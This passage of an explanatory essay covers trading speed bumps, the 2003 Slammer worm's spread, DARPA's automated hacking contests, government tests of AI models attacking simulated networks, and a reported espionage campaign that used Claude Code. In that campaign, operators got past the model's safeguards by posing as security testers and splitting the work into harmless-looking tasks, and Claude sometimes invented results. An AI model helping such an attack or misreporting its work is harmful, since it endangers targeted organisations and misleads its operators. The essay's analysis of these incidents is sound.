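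A delay that applied equally to everything would not change who wins. In the £40 example, the seller's cancellation would go through the same coil as the rivals' orders, and all six messages would arrive 350 microseconds later in the same sequence. The coil protects only the orders that IEX can change without sending a message through it. Most trading on IEX involves hidden orders, many of which are priced at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on all exchanges. When those prices move, IEX's own computers reprice the hidden orders while the snipers' messages are still in the coil. The 350 microseconds give IEX enough time to do this without being as fast as the fastest trading firms. The consultancy Greenwich Associates reports that some people call the delay asymmetrical for this reason. IEX also delays outgoing messages, so traders can't learn of a purchase there and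 withdraw their offers on other exchanges before the rest of the buyer's orders arrive.

When IEX applied to become a full exchange, hedge funds and other opponents argued that its prices would be stale and unreliable, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*. The dispute was about whether IEX's prices qualified under the Order Protection Rule, which protects only prices that traders can reach immediately. The SEC approved IEX on 17 June 2016, and its staff advised that a delay of less than one millisecond was too small to matter. According to the National Law Review, the staff reasoned that distance and equipment already delay orders between exchanges by at least as much. Some of the exchanges that had objected then planned delays of their own, as WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* describes.

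IEX moved shares to its new exchange in alphabetical order, so researchers could compare those that had moved with those still waiting. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average, especially for shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. Firms with standing offers also lost less to better-informed or faster traders. The results for how well prices reflected information were mixed. Prices improved in this respect on average, but their movements became more predictable in the shares that IEX traded most.

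Hu's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because IEX already used its coil as a private venue before it became an exchange. For each share, the change was that the rule began to protect IEX's displayed prices, so traders elsewhere could no longer ignore them. Hu, then an economist at the SEC, thinks the gains may be related to a fall in "sweep risk", which involves intermarket sweep orders. The results show that a market can include one delayed exchange without obvious harm, but not what would happen if most exchanges added delays.

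IEX has since planned an exchange for options (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price) that goes further, both slowing incoming orders and cancelling and repricing market makers' offers on their behalf. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, sued to block it, calling the delay anticompetitive and discriminatory (Minsky 2026, *New IEX Options Exchange Is Anticompetitive, 11th Circ. Told*). The company also denied that latency arbitrage was a real problem. On 29 May 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Citadel, finding substantial evidence that latency arbitrage discourages many market makers from making offers in options (Bloomberg 2026, *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue*). In June the SEC proposed scrapping the Order Protection Rule (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). If it does, other exchanges will no longer have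 to respect IEX's share prices, and whether IEX's delay counts as "immediate" will matter much less.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Cramton and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at the single price at which supply meets demand. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rival gains only if news breaks so late in the interval that its order arrives before the auction and its rival's arrives after. With intervals of 100,000 microseconds, the chance of that is 1 in 20,000. Otherwise both orders go into the same auction, where the higher bid wins. In the £40 example, the seller would have up to a tenth of a second to cancel. If it failed, the five rivals would outbid one another until the price was close to £10.05, and the seller would lose almost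 nothing.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predicted from their theory that batching would make mini flash crashes less likely, because firms that no longer feared sniping would offer more shares at each price. Ambac's 25-millisecond fall in 2009 would probably have fitted inside one interval, so a single auction would have replaced its twenty downward steps. The price could still have fallen 14% if hardly anyone had been waiting to buy. Batching would remove the profit from being slightly faster, but trading would still be too fast for people, who cannot react in the tenth of a second between auctions.

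Large exchanges have not adopted the idea. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Lee and Shim, suggests this is because exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data to the firms in the race. An exchange that ended the race on its own platform would win business at first, but if its rivals copied it, all of them would lose that income.

### Johnson's warning about delays

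Neil Johnson, who led the work on the 18,520 price jumps, worried that deliberate delays might cause jumps of their own. In *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017), he argued that nobody knew how a 350-microsecond delay would affect the whole network of exchanges. His evidence is half a second of trading in one stock, that of the Canadian oil company Suncor. Trades made at different moments reached the public record in three bunches. A few milliseconds after the first bunch, the slope of the price changed; a few milliseconds after the second, the price swung widely; and a few milliseconds after the third, it collapsed. Johnson's explanation is that programs relying on the slower public record mistook each bunch for a sudden burst of activity and rushed to trade.

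This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one example can't show how often it happens, or that the bunches caused the price changes. The order of events fits Johnson's account, but a surge of trading could also have clogged the reporting system and moved the price at the same time. Telling these explanations apart would require data on many bunches, including those that no price change followed, and on similar price changes with no bunch before them.

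The delay in the Suncor example also differs from the one at IEX, as Johnson partly acknowledges when he notes that the example predates the IEX coil. The Suncor reports bunched because some trades waited longer than others. A coil delays every message by the same amount, so two messages sent 10 microseconds apart still arrive 10 microseconds apart. If many exchanges added delays of different lengths, messages sent at different moments could sometimes arrive together. Hu's results don't rule this out, because they concern average trading costs, while Johnson is worried about rare shocks. A proper test would need microsecond data, and Johnson asked for researchers to get access to it.

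### How trading passed human speed

As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the first-come, first-served rule dates from that era. On a trading floor, nobody could tell which of two shouts came a thousandth of a second earlier, so there was little to gain from being slightly faster. Exchanges kept the rule when they automated, and computers apply it even to differences that small.

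The incentive to be faster does not depend on how quickly people can react. A firm that overtakes its rivals gains as much by cutting its response time from 60 microseconds to 50 as by cutting it from 300 milliseconds to 200. Competition therefore made trading faster than people can respond, without anyone deciding that it should. By 2005, when the median price gap between the futures and the fund lasted 97 milliseconds, people were already too slow to exploit half of the gaps, and trading has become even faster since.

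A trading firm can speed up on its own, but it loses races if it slows down while its rivals don't. Companies deploying AI agents may face the same pressure. IEX could slow trading only by delaying everyone who traded there. It needed a regulator's approval to do that for shares, and a court ruling before it could open its options exchange.

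## The Slammer worm of 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to open a file or click a link. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, and within minutes it was spreading faster than people could respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier.

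Slammer's traffic overloaded networks and crashed some of their equipment, though the worm contained no code to damage the computers it infected. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines failed, and emergency call-takers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center press release that a slightly larger version could have erased hard drives.

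### One small packet and no reply

Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each. The program was 376 bytes long, so it fit in a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. The database software it attacked accepted such packets without first setting up a connection. One packet could therefore infect a vulnerable computer, and the sender could move on to the next address without waiting for an answer.

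Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001, had to open a connection to each address before it could send itself. Most random addresses gave no answer, so it spent most of its time waiting. It made 99 attempts in parallel, but Weaver, Staniford and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that each infected computer tried only about six addresses a second. Each copy of Slammer averaged about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed reached 26,000. Slammer did not wait for replies, so its speed was limited only by how much data each computer's connection could carry.

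### The growth equation

Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection through a fixed population with the logistic equation, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to Code Red. If a is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, then

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here K is the number of vulnerable computers that each copy infects per unit of time at the start. The factor (1 − a) slows the growth later, when copies increasingly hit computers that already have the worm. In the solution, the odds a/(1 − a) double every 0.69/K units of time.

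In Slammer's first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second), according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a technical report by the same researchers. That makes K about 0.082 per second, or 4.9 new victims per copy per minute. (The report gives seven, which is the number of doublings in a minute.) Suppose the worm started on one computer and 75,000 were vulnerable.

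| Time after release | Infected, according to the equation |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 130 computers, or 0.2% |
| 2 minutes | About 14,000, or 19% |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | Half |
| 2 minutes 45 seconds | 90% |

An administrator who noticed the worm after one minute would have had less than two minutes to protect most of the world's vulnerable computers.

One can also estimate K without watching the worm grow. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a study of how to contain worms, give it for a worm that searches at random as

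K = r × N / 2³²

where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. With r at 4,000 and N at 75,000, K is 0.070 and the doubling time is 9.9 seconds, slightly slower than the measured one. About 88,000 vulnerable computers would give 8.5 seconds. That is plausible, because 75,000 is a minimum. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but errors in Slammer's random-number generator meant that some copies never tried the networks they were monitoring.

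### Why the spread slowed

The outbreak followed the equation only at first. After about three minutes, Slammer was trying more than 55 million addresses a second across the internet, and the rate stopped rising. About 14,000 copies would produce that rate at the early average of 4,000 addresses a second each, and the equation gives about that many infected computers after two minutes. Later copies added little because they shared the same congested connections with earlier ones, and some networks shut down under the load.

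At 55 million addresses a second, a random search reaches any given address once every 78 seconds on average. At that rate, going from 19% infected to 90% would take a little under three minutes, so the whole spread would take about five. This estimate is rough because the worm reached its top speed gradually and failing networks cut off some targets, but it is consistent with the ten-minute limit the researchers report. Congestion therefore gave defenders a few more minutes at most.

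### What administrators did, and what they could have done

Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's packets, which was unusually easy because the packets were distinctive and went to a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that few essential services used. If Slammer had attacked ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm. The blocks relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread, because the worm had long since infected almost every vulnerable computer. Moore and colleagues concluded that there was "no conceivable way for system administrators to respond to threats of this speed". They added that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

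The timings support the first conclusion. At a hundredth of its speed, Slammer would have needed about four and a half hours to reach 90% of its targets, and blocking it within an hour would have limited it to about twenty computers. But administrators noticed Slammer because it congested their networks, and a worm that slow would not have done so in its first hour.

People had more time to respond to Code Red, a slower worm. On 19 July 2001 it infected 359,104 computers in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute, according to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001). Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes, though the Slammer researchers give 37 minutes. Some owners repaired, restarted or disconnected their servers during the day, but the worm had reached most of its targets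 before it stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed. When it resumed on 1 August, K had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between.

Administrators in 2001 could therefore make a difference over days, but not over hours. Part of the delay was in recognising an outbreak. Staniford and colleagues noted that specialists identified new worms mainly by discussing them on a few e-mail lists, which took hours at best. They proposed a national or international centre, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with automatic sensors across the internet.

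### Worms that would not need to search

About one internet address in 57,000 belonged to a computer that Slammer could infect. At 4,000 attempts a second, a copy of the worm needed about 14 seconds to find one. Staniford and colleagues had pointed out the year before that a worm could skip this search if the attacker knew in advance which computers were vulnerable. They called this a flash worm and estimated that it could infect almost all vulnerable servers on the internet in under thirty seconds.

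A worm that doesn't have to search for vulnerable computers can spread in a few rounds of copying, each lasting little longer than a message takes to cross the network. *The top speed of flash worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a flash version of Slammer using measured internet delays and concluded that the earlier estimate of thirty seconds was far too long. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds, slightly less time than ordinary adults needed to choose between two buttons.

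| Worm | Computers infected | Time | What limited its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,104 | Under 14 hours | Waiting for replies |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 90% of targets within 10 minutes | Bandwidth and random search |
| Flash worm, simulated | 95% of 1 million | 510 milliseconds | Network delay |

The flash worm's spread time is a theoretical lower limit. An attacker would need an accurate list of targets, and the simulation does not measure how hard it would be to keep that list current and secret. Nobody is known to have released such a worm on the internet.

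### How fast automatic blocking must be

If people are too slow to block a worm, software has to do it. *Internet Quarantine* used simulations to find out how quickly software would have to detect a worm, spread the warning and start blocking. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and each copy making ten infection attempts a second. The researchers considered it contained if, in 95 out of 100 simulated outbreaks, it infected at most 1% of those computers within 24 hours.

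A copy of a worm that makes ten infection attempts a second needs about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. A system that blocks all traffic from each infected computer must act within that time to stop most copies before they reproduce, so that the outbreak dies out. The corresponding time for Slammer is 1/K, or about 12 seconds.

A system that recognises the worm's own code and discards any packet containing it had two hours to respond. It had longer than a system that blocks a list of infected computers, because one warning protects against every copy of the worm, while the list needs a new entry for each victim. For a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, the limit fell to two minutes. By the formula for K, that worm's infections would double every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's pace. The equation gives a similar limit for Slammer itself. Such a system would have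 had to act everywhere within about 1 minute 50 seconds to keep Slammer to 10% of its targets, and within about 80 seconds to keep it to 1%.

These limits assume that every computer starts filtering at the same moment. In more realistic simulations, where only some networks had filters, a worm like Code Red could infect more than a quarter of its targets even when three-quarters of customer networks had filters. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers held infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through a few large networks. But when each copy of the worm tried 100 addresses a second, even filters at the 100 largest networks could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. Those filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

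Even a small gap in filtering would let the worm keep spreading. If filters stopped 99.7% of Slammer's packets and the rest got through evenly, K would fall to 0.3% of its value, and the number of infected computers would double every 47 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds. That is roughly Code Red's pace, which was still too fast for the people who faced it. The filters would give people hours instead of minutes to respond, which would help only if they used the time to repair computers.

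### Why later worms were slower

Fast worms have so far mostly not become the standard tool for attackers that the Slammer researchers expected. Witty, a worm of March 2004, also fitted into one packet, but only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable and it took about 45 minutes to infect most of them. No later worm is known to have spread across the open internet as fast as Slammer.

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing that required an exchange of messages with each target, so it had to wait for replies, as Code Red did. It also checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. About seven hours after the outbreak began, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address while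 studying the program, which largely halted that version. He could affect the worm worldwide only because it spread slowly enough for him to respond and he was able to register the address it checked.

NotPetya, on 27 June 2017, started from a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread inside the networks of companies that had installed the update, using passwords it found on infected computers and the same Windows flaw. It could spread extremely fast inside a single network, and reportedly disabled a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, but it was not built to search the whole internet. Slammer's worldwide reach at that speed has therefore not recurred, though a company's staff may still have less than a minute to respond.

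The formula for K helps explain the change, since a worm slows down if fewer computers are vulnerable or if each copy tries fewer addresses. Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP in 2004, which blocked most messages that a computer had not asked for. Home routers do much the same, and many internet providers block traffic to the ports that worms have attacked. Automatic updates shorten how long a flaw stays open, and protections in modern operating systems make flaws like the one Slammer used harder to exploit. If these measures cut the number of reachable vulnerable computers by 90%, the doubling time would grow tenfold. They are also in place before an outbreak starts, so nobody has to react in time. But they depend on people installing fixes. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw that WannaCry used two months before that attack, and many organisations had still not installed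 the fix when NotPetya arrived.

Attackers' motives may matter as much as the defences. Slammer was noticed within minutes and earned its author nothing, whereas criminals who steal data or rent out infected computers gain more from a worm that nobody notices. The newer internet addressing system, IPv6, also has so many addresses that a random search would almost never find a computer. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, so it would be rash to conclude that a fast worm is no longer possible.

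### Identical copies and competing traders

Slammer spread faster than people could react, but its copies barely responded to one another. Each copy repeatedly chose an address and sent it a packet, whatever the others were doing. The copies affected one another only by using up shared bandwidth and reaching targets first, both of which slowed the worm. Trading programs, by contrast, respond to one another's orders.

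A worm is much easier to predict from a single copy than a market is from a single trading program. The early course of an outbreak depends almost entirely on how many addresses each copy tries per second and how many computers are vulnerable. Different worms can interact more than copies of the same worm do. The spread of Code Red slowed for a while in August 2001 because an unrelated worm, Code Red II, was competing for the same servers. Systems that choose their own new methods of attack would also be harder to predict.

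Disconnecting a computer infected with a worm always removes a source of infection and never makes the remaining copies more dangerous, whereas switching off a trading program can make a market crash worse. Blocking a worm on one network helps even if other networks don't block it, but a few unprotected networks may be enough to keep it spreading.

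## Machines that attack and defend software on their own

Slammer's copies kept sending the same packet whatever anyone did to stop them. In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven programs that could respond to their opponents attacked one another for nine hours. Each could find flaws in software, exploit them in its rivals' copies and repair its own. Researchers call such programs cyber reasoning systems.

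### Rounds of six minutes

People built the seven systems, but nobody could help them once the final began. Each system received its own copies of the same unfamiliar programs, in which the organisers had planted flaws. It could install repaired copies and submit attacks against its rivals' copies. A referee computer ran the attacks and checked whether each copy still worked properly. The final had 96 rounds, averaging about five and three-quarter minutes each, including breaks, based on the start and end times in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

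The organisers' broadcast showed two contradictory scoring formulas, according to the security blogger fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, who found this one in the event's brochure:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Each program's score in a round was its availability multiplied by its security and its evaluation, and a system's total was the sum of these scores. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a program malfunctioned, slowed down or used more memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system had broken into through the same program. A system couldn't win by making its programs refuse all requests, because they would be secure but their availability, and therefore their score, would be zero.

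Installing a repair also took the program out of service for a round. Suppose a system has no working attack of its own, and its repaired program runs slightly worse, with an availability of 0.9. The unrepaired program earns 200 points a round if nobody attacks it and 100 if somebody does. The repaired one earns nothing in the first round and 180 in each later one. If an attack is already under way, repairing loses 100 points in the first round and gains 80 in each later one, so the system comes out ahead after two more rounds. If no attack ever comes, repairing loses 200 points in the first round and 20 in each later one. A system that repaired every flaw it found would therefore do worse than one that waited for signs of an attack.

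Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, nearly three hours of the contest, as Computerworld reported. Its early lead survived partly because, under the scoring rule, the programs it had already installed kept earning points and it lost none to further repairs.

The systems responded to one another, but slowly by the standards of a stock exchange. They could examine the traffic reaching their programs and the repaired copies their rivals installed. If an attack succeeded, the victim might install a repair, which the attacker could then study for a way around it. Each move took at least one round, so an exchange of three moves took at least 15 minutes. A person watching a single program could have kept up, but the rules kept people out, and the number of programs and opponents would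 have overwhelmed them anyway. According to Computerworld, the systems were also applying preset policies, so they adapted only by choosing among responses their designers had foreseen.

Mayhem then became the first machine to play against human teams in the main contest at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention (DARPA, 2016). The organisers adopted the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part. It finished last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams. The human teams had their own analysis software, so the result is weak evidence about unaided human ability. It does suggest that in 2016 people with tools still beat a machine working alone, in a contest that gave them days to think.

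### Language models and older tools in 2025

In DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, systems could no longer attack each other. Seven finalists searched real open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and repairing them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. The rules again banned human help.

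The finalists combined language models with methods that are decades older, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash is hard evidence of a flaw, but fuzzing can run for days without reaching the flawed code. A language model can read the code, suggest where a flaw may lie, write inputs likely to reach it and draft a repair. Its suggestions are often wrong, so ordinary software then has to confirm that the crash is real, that the repair stops it and that the program still passes its tests. Spending in the final reflects this division of labour. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000, of which $82,000 paid for 1.9 million language-model queries and the rest for ordinary computing.

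The same slides list 70 planted flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA later gave figures of 86% and 68%, which match 54 and 43 out of 63, so the organisers probably dropped seven planted flaws from the count. On either count, the systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found, up from 68% in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 22 and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024).

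Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The $152 appears to include spending on failures, since dividing the total spending by it gives about 2,400 successes. The 45-minute average can only cover repairs that worked.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java code and none of the six in C code. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the software's maintainers had independently found and repaired one of the C flaws at about the same time. The sample is small, but the gap between the languages suggests that the success rate on planted flaws may not carry over to all real software.

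### Simulated attacks on company networks

Since 2025, language models have improved quickly at attacking software as well as repairing it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measures this partly by estimating how long a human expert would need for each task and then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

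AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months. At the newer rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the older one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because the tests contain only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar doubling time from the research firm Lyptus, 5.7 months since 2024.

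These doubling times measure how much human work a model can replace, not how fast the model works. A model that took a week to do a task that takes a person 16 minutes would get the same credit as one that did it in a second.

AISI's tests on simulated networks give a better idea of pace. In one, the model starts inside a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. The network had weak defences, and AISI had built in the route through it.

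AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

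Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a network configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

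If an attack takes 15 hours, a security team working in shifts would have time to notice it and cut it off. But a hundred attempts would cost under $17,000 at the median price, and an attacker could run them all at once against different organisations. Defenders as a whole are therefore under pressure from the number of attacks as much as from the speed of any one of them.

### The decisions that human attackers kept

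Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a real campaign. In September 2025 the company found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its operators posed as security testers and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

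Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its first announcement put the peak at thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is about a thousand times slower. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests would take almost half an hour. Since Claude was working on several targets in parallel, even the corrected rate measures throughput rather than how quickly Claude responded to any one event.

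The operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the target, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The AI waited for its operators at these points, so the campaign was not fully automated. The operators also had to check the AI's claims, because Claude sometimes invented results or reported passwords that didn't work.

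Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's account. The company published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and it could see only what happened on its own service. It also sells AI for defence, a use the report recommends. Still, its admission that its own model invented results is unflattering, and the limits it describes match what testers find. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them, far longer than the model's work took.

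### Which steps take seconds, and which take weeks

Security companies and journalists often describe cyber conflict as happening "at machine speed". The figures below show how unevenly that phrase applies. The figures from real attacks and organisations come from *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian article that collects several companies' findings.

| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
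|---|---|---|
| An attacking agent issues its next command | 2.4 seconds | CrowdStrike's estimate of about 1,500 commands an hour |
| An agent changes its approach after a failure | 29 seconds | An attack on health organisations in Argentina, 2026 |
| An intruder moves from the first computer to another | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike's investigations |
| A system repairs a flaw | 45 minutes on average | AI Cyber Challenge |
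| A model takes over a hardened network | 15.4 hours at the median | GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy |
| Staff contain an attack they have detected | 28 hours | A Dutch security institute, September 2026 |
| An organisation finishes fixing a flaw that attackers already exploit | 43 days at the median | Verizon, 2026 |

Companies like CrowdStrike, which sell protection against such attacks, have an interest in making attackers look fast, and the fastest cases are the ones that make headlines. But the long times at the bottom of the table don't depend on CrowdStrike, and they show where defenders lose the most time. The Dutch institute noticed within 19 minutes that it had intruders, who had handed much of their work to AI agents. It then took 19 hours to prepare its first response and nine more to contain the attack, so a faster alarm could have saved it at most 19 minutes.

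Attackers usually begin exploiting a newly disclosed flaw long before most organisations have fixed it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of this drop came before language-model agents could do the work, so AI can't be its main cause. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to fix flaws rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Verizon. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a particular organisation may not be attacked until months after the first attack elsewhere. Still, the gap is wide, and cheap agents let attackers try more organisations before they fix the flaw. After researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, on 21 October 2026, the web company Cloudflare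 saw hacking attempts rise into the millions. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* cautions that it isn't clear whether AI was behind them.

Of these cases, the Argentine attack comes closest to machines reacting to each other outside a contest. CrowdStrike found two agents, one choosing the tasks and the other carrying them out. Defences blocked the first break-in attempt. The agents tried something else 29 seconds later, and after another 17 minutes they had obtained protected passwords from a central server. This was one exchange, and only the attacker adapted, since the article mentions no defensive system that changed its behaviour in response. The attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, covered in a later section, involved far more agents.

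A feedback loop like those in markets would require defending agents to change their tactics without waiting for approval, and attacking agents to respond to those changes. The Cyber Grand Challenge had such a loop, at about six minutes per move. Outside contests, the published cases involve fast attackers, fixed automatic defences and slow human responders. Unreported loops may exist, because companies rarely publish how their defences responded to an attack.

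### Who gains from speed

DARPA hoped from the start that machines would help defenders. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes speed and scale as a way to overturn an "attacker-dominated status quo". Defenders have some advantages, since a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called 45 minutes and $152 "game changing" compared with the time a person would need.

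Attacking agents are also easier to fool than people, for now. The Straits Times reports a test by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. When an intruder touches a decoy, it raises an alarm that is unlikely to be false. In another test, by Ensign InfoSecurity, all ten models broke in, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. The results from Zero Energy, published some months later, suggest that these difficulties may not last. Agents may also become harder to fool once attackers train or instruct them to expect decoys.

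The opposing view is partly that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose agent chooses badly loses a few dollars and tries again. If a defending agent wrongly isolates a hospital's computers, doctors lose access to patients' records. In *Tietoturva ei enää ehdi odottaa ihmistä*, a Finnish article from ETN, Hossein Jazi, a researcher at the security company Fortinet, argues that defence must become as fast and autonomous as attack. The article adds that automatic countermeasures must not do more harm than the attack itself. Defenders therefore have a good reason to keep a person in the loop, and attackers have much less. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge also agreed to publish their systems, and an attacker can use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

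The NCSC's account of recent attacks in Britain supports the second view in the short term. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the centre's finding that attackers who used AI agents exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, more organisations reported AI-assisted attacks to the centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may reflect greater awareness, since the centre issued guidance on such attacks that month.

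Automation helps the side whose slowest step it speeds up. Attackers used to need skilled people for hours or days per target, and agents now do much of that work. Defenders spend most of their time deciding on, testing and installing repairs, and writing the repairs faster doesn't shorten those steps. An official from ARPA-H, a US health research agency, said at the AI Cyber Challenge that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*). Defenders will probably gain most where the supplier runs the software itself, as with many online services, because it can install a repair for all its customers within hours. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily switch off or update will probably be worse off for years.

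## Inverters and protection devices on power grids

Unlike trading and hacking, which became faster than people within a few decades, power grids were never controlled by hand on timescales below a second. Spinning machinery and automatic switches did that work long before computers, while operators managed changes over minutes and hours. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines now feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. These sources are replacing generators whose first response to a disturbance depended only on their weight and speed.

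### From spinning mass to software

The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and large generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, generators shut themselves off to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Grids have several layers of response to counter this.

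| Time after a disturbance | What responds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Spinning generators | Give up stored energy as they slow |
| Tens of milliseconds | Protective relays | Detect a short circuit and cut off the faulty line |
| Under a second to several seconds | Batteries, then governors on power stations | Raise output as the frequency falls |
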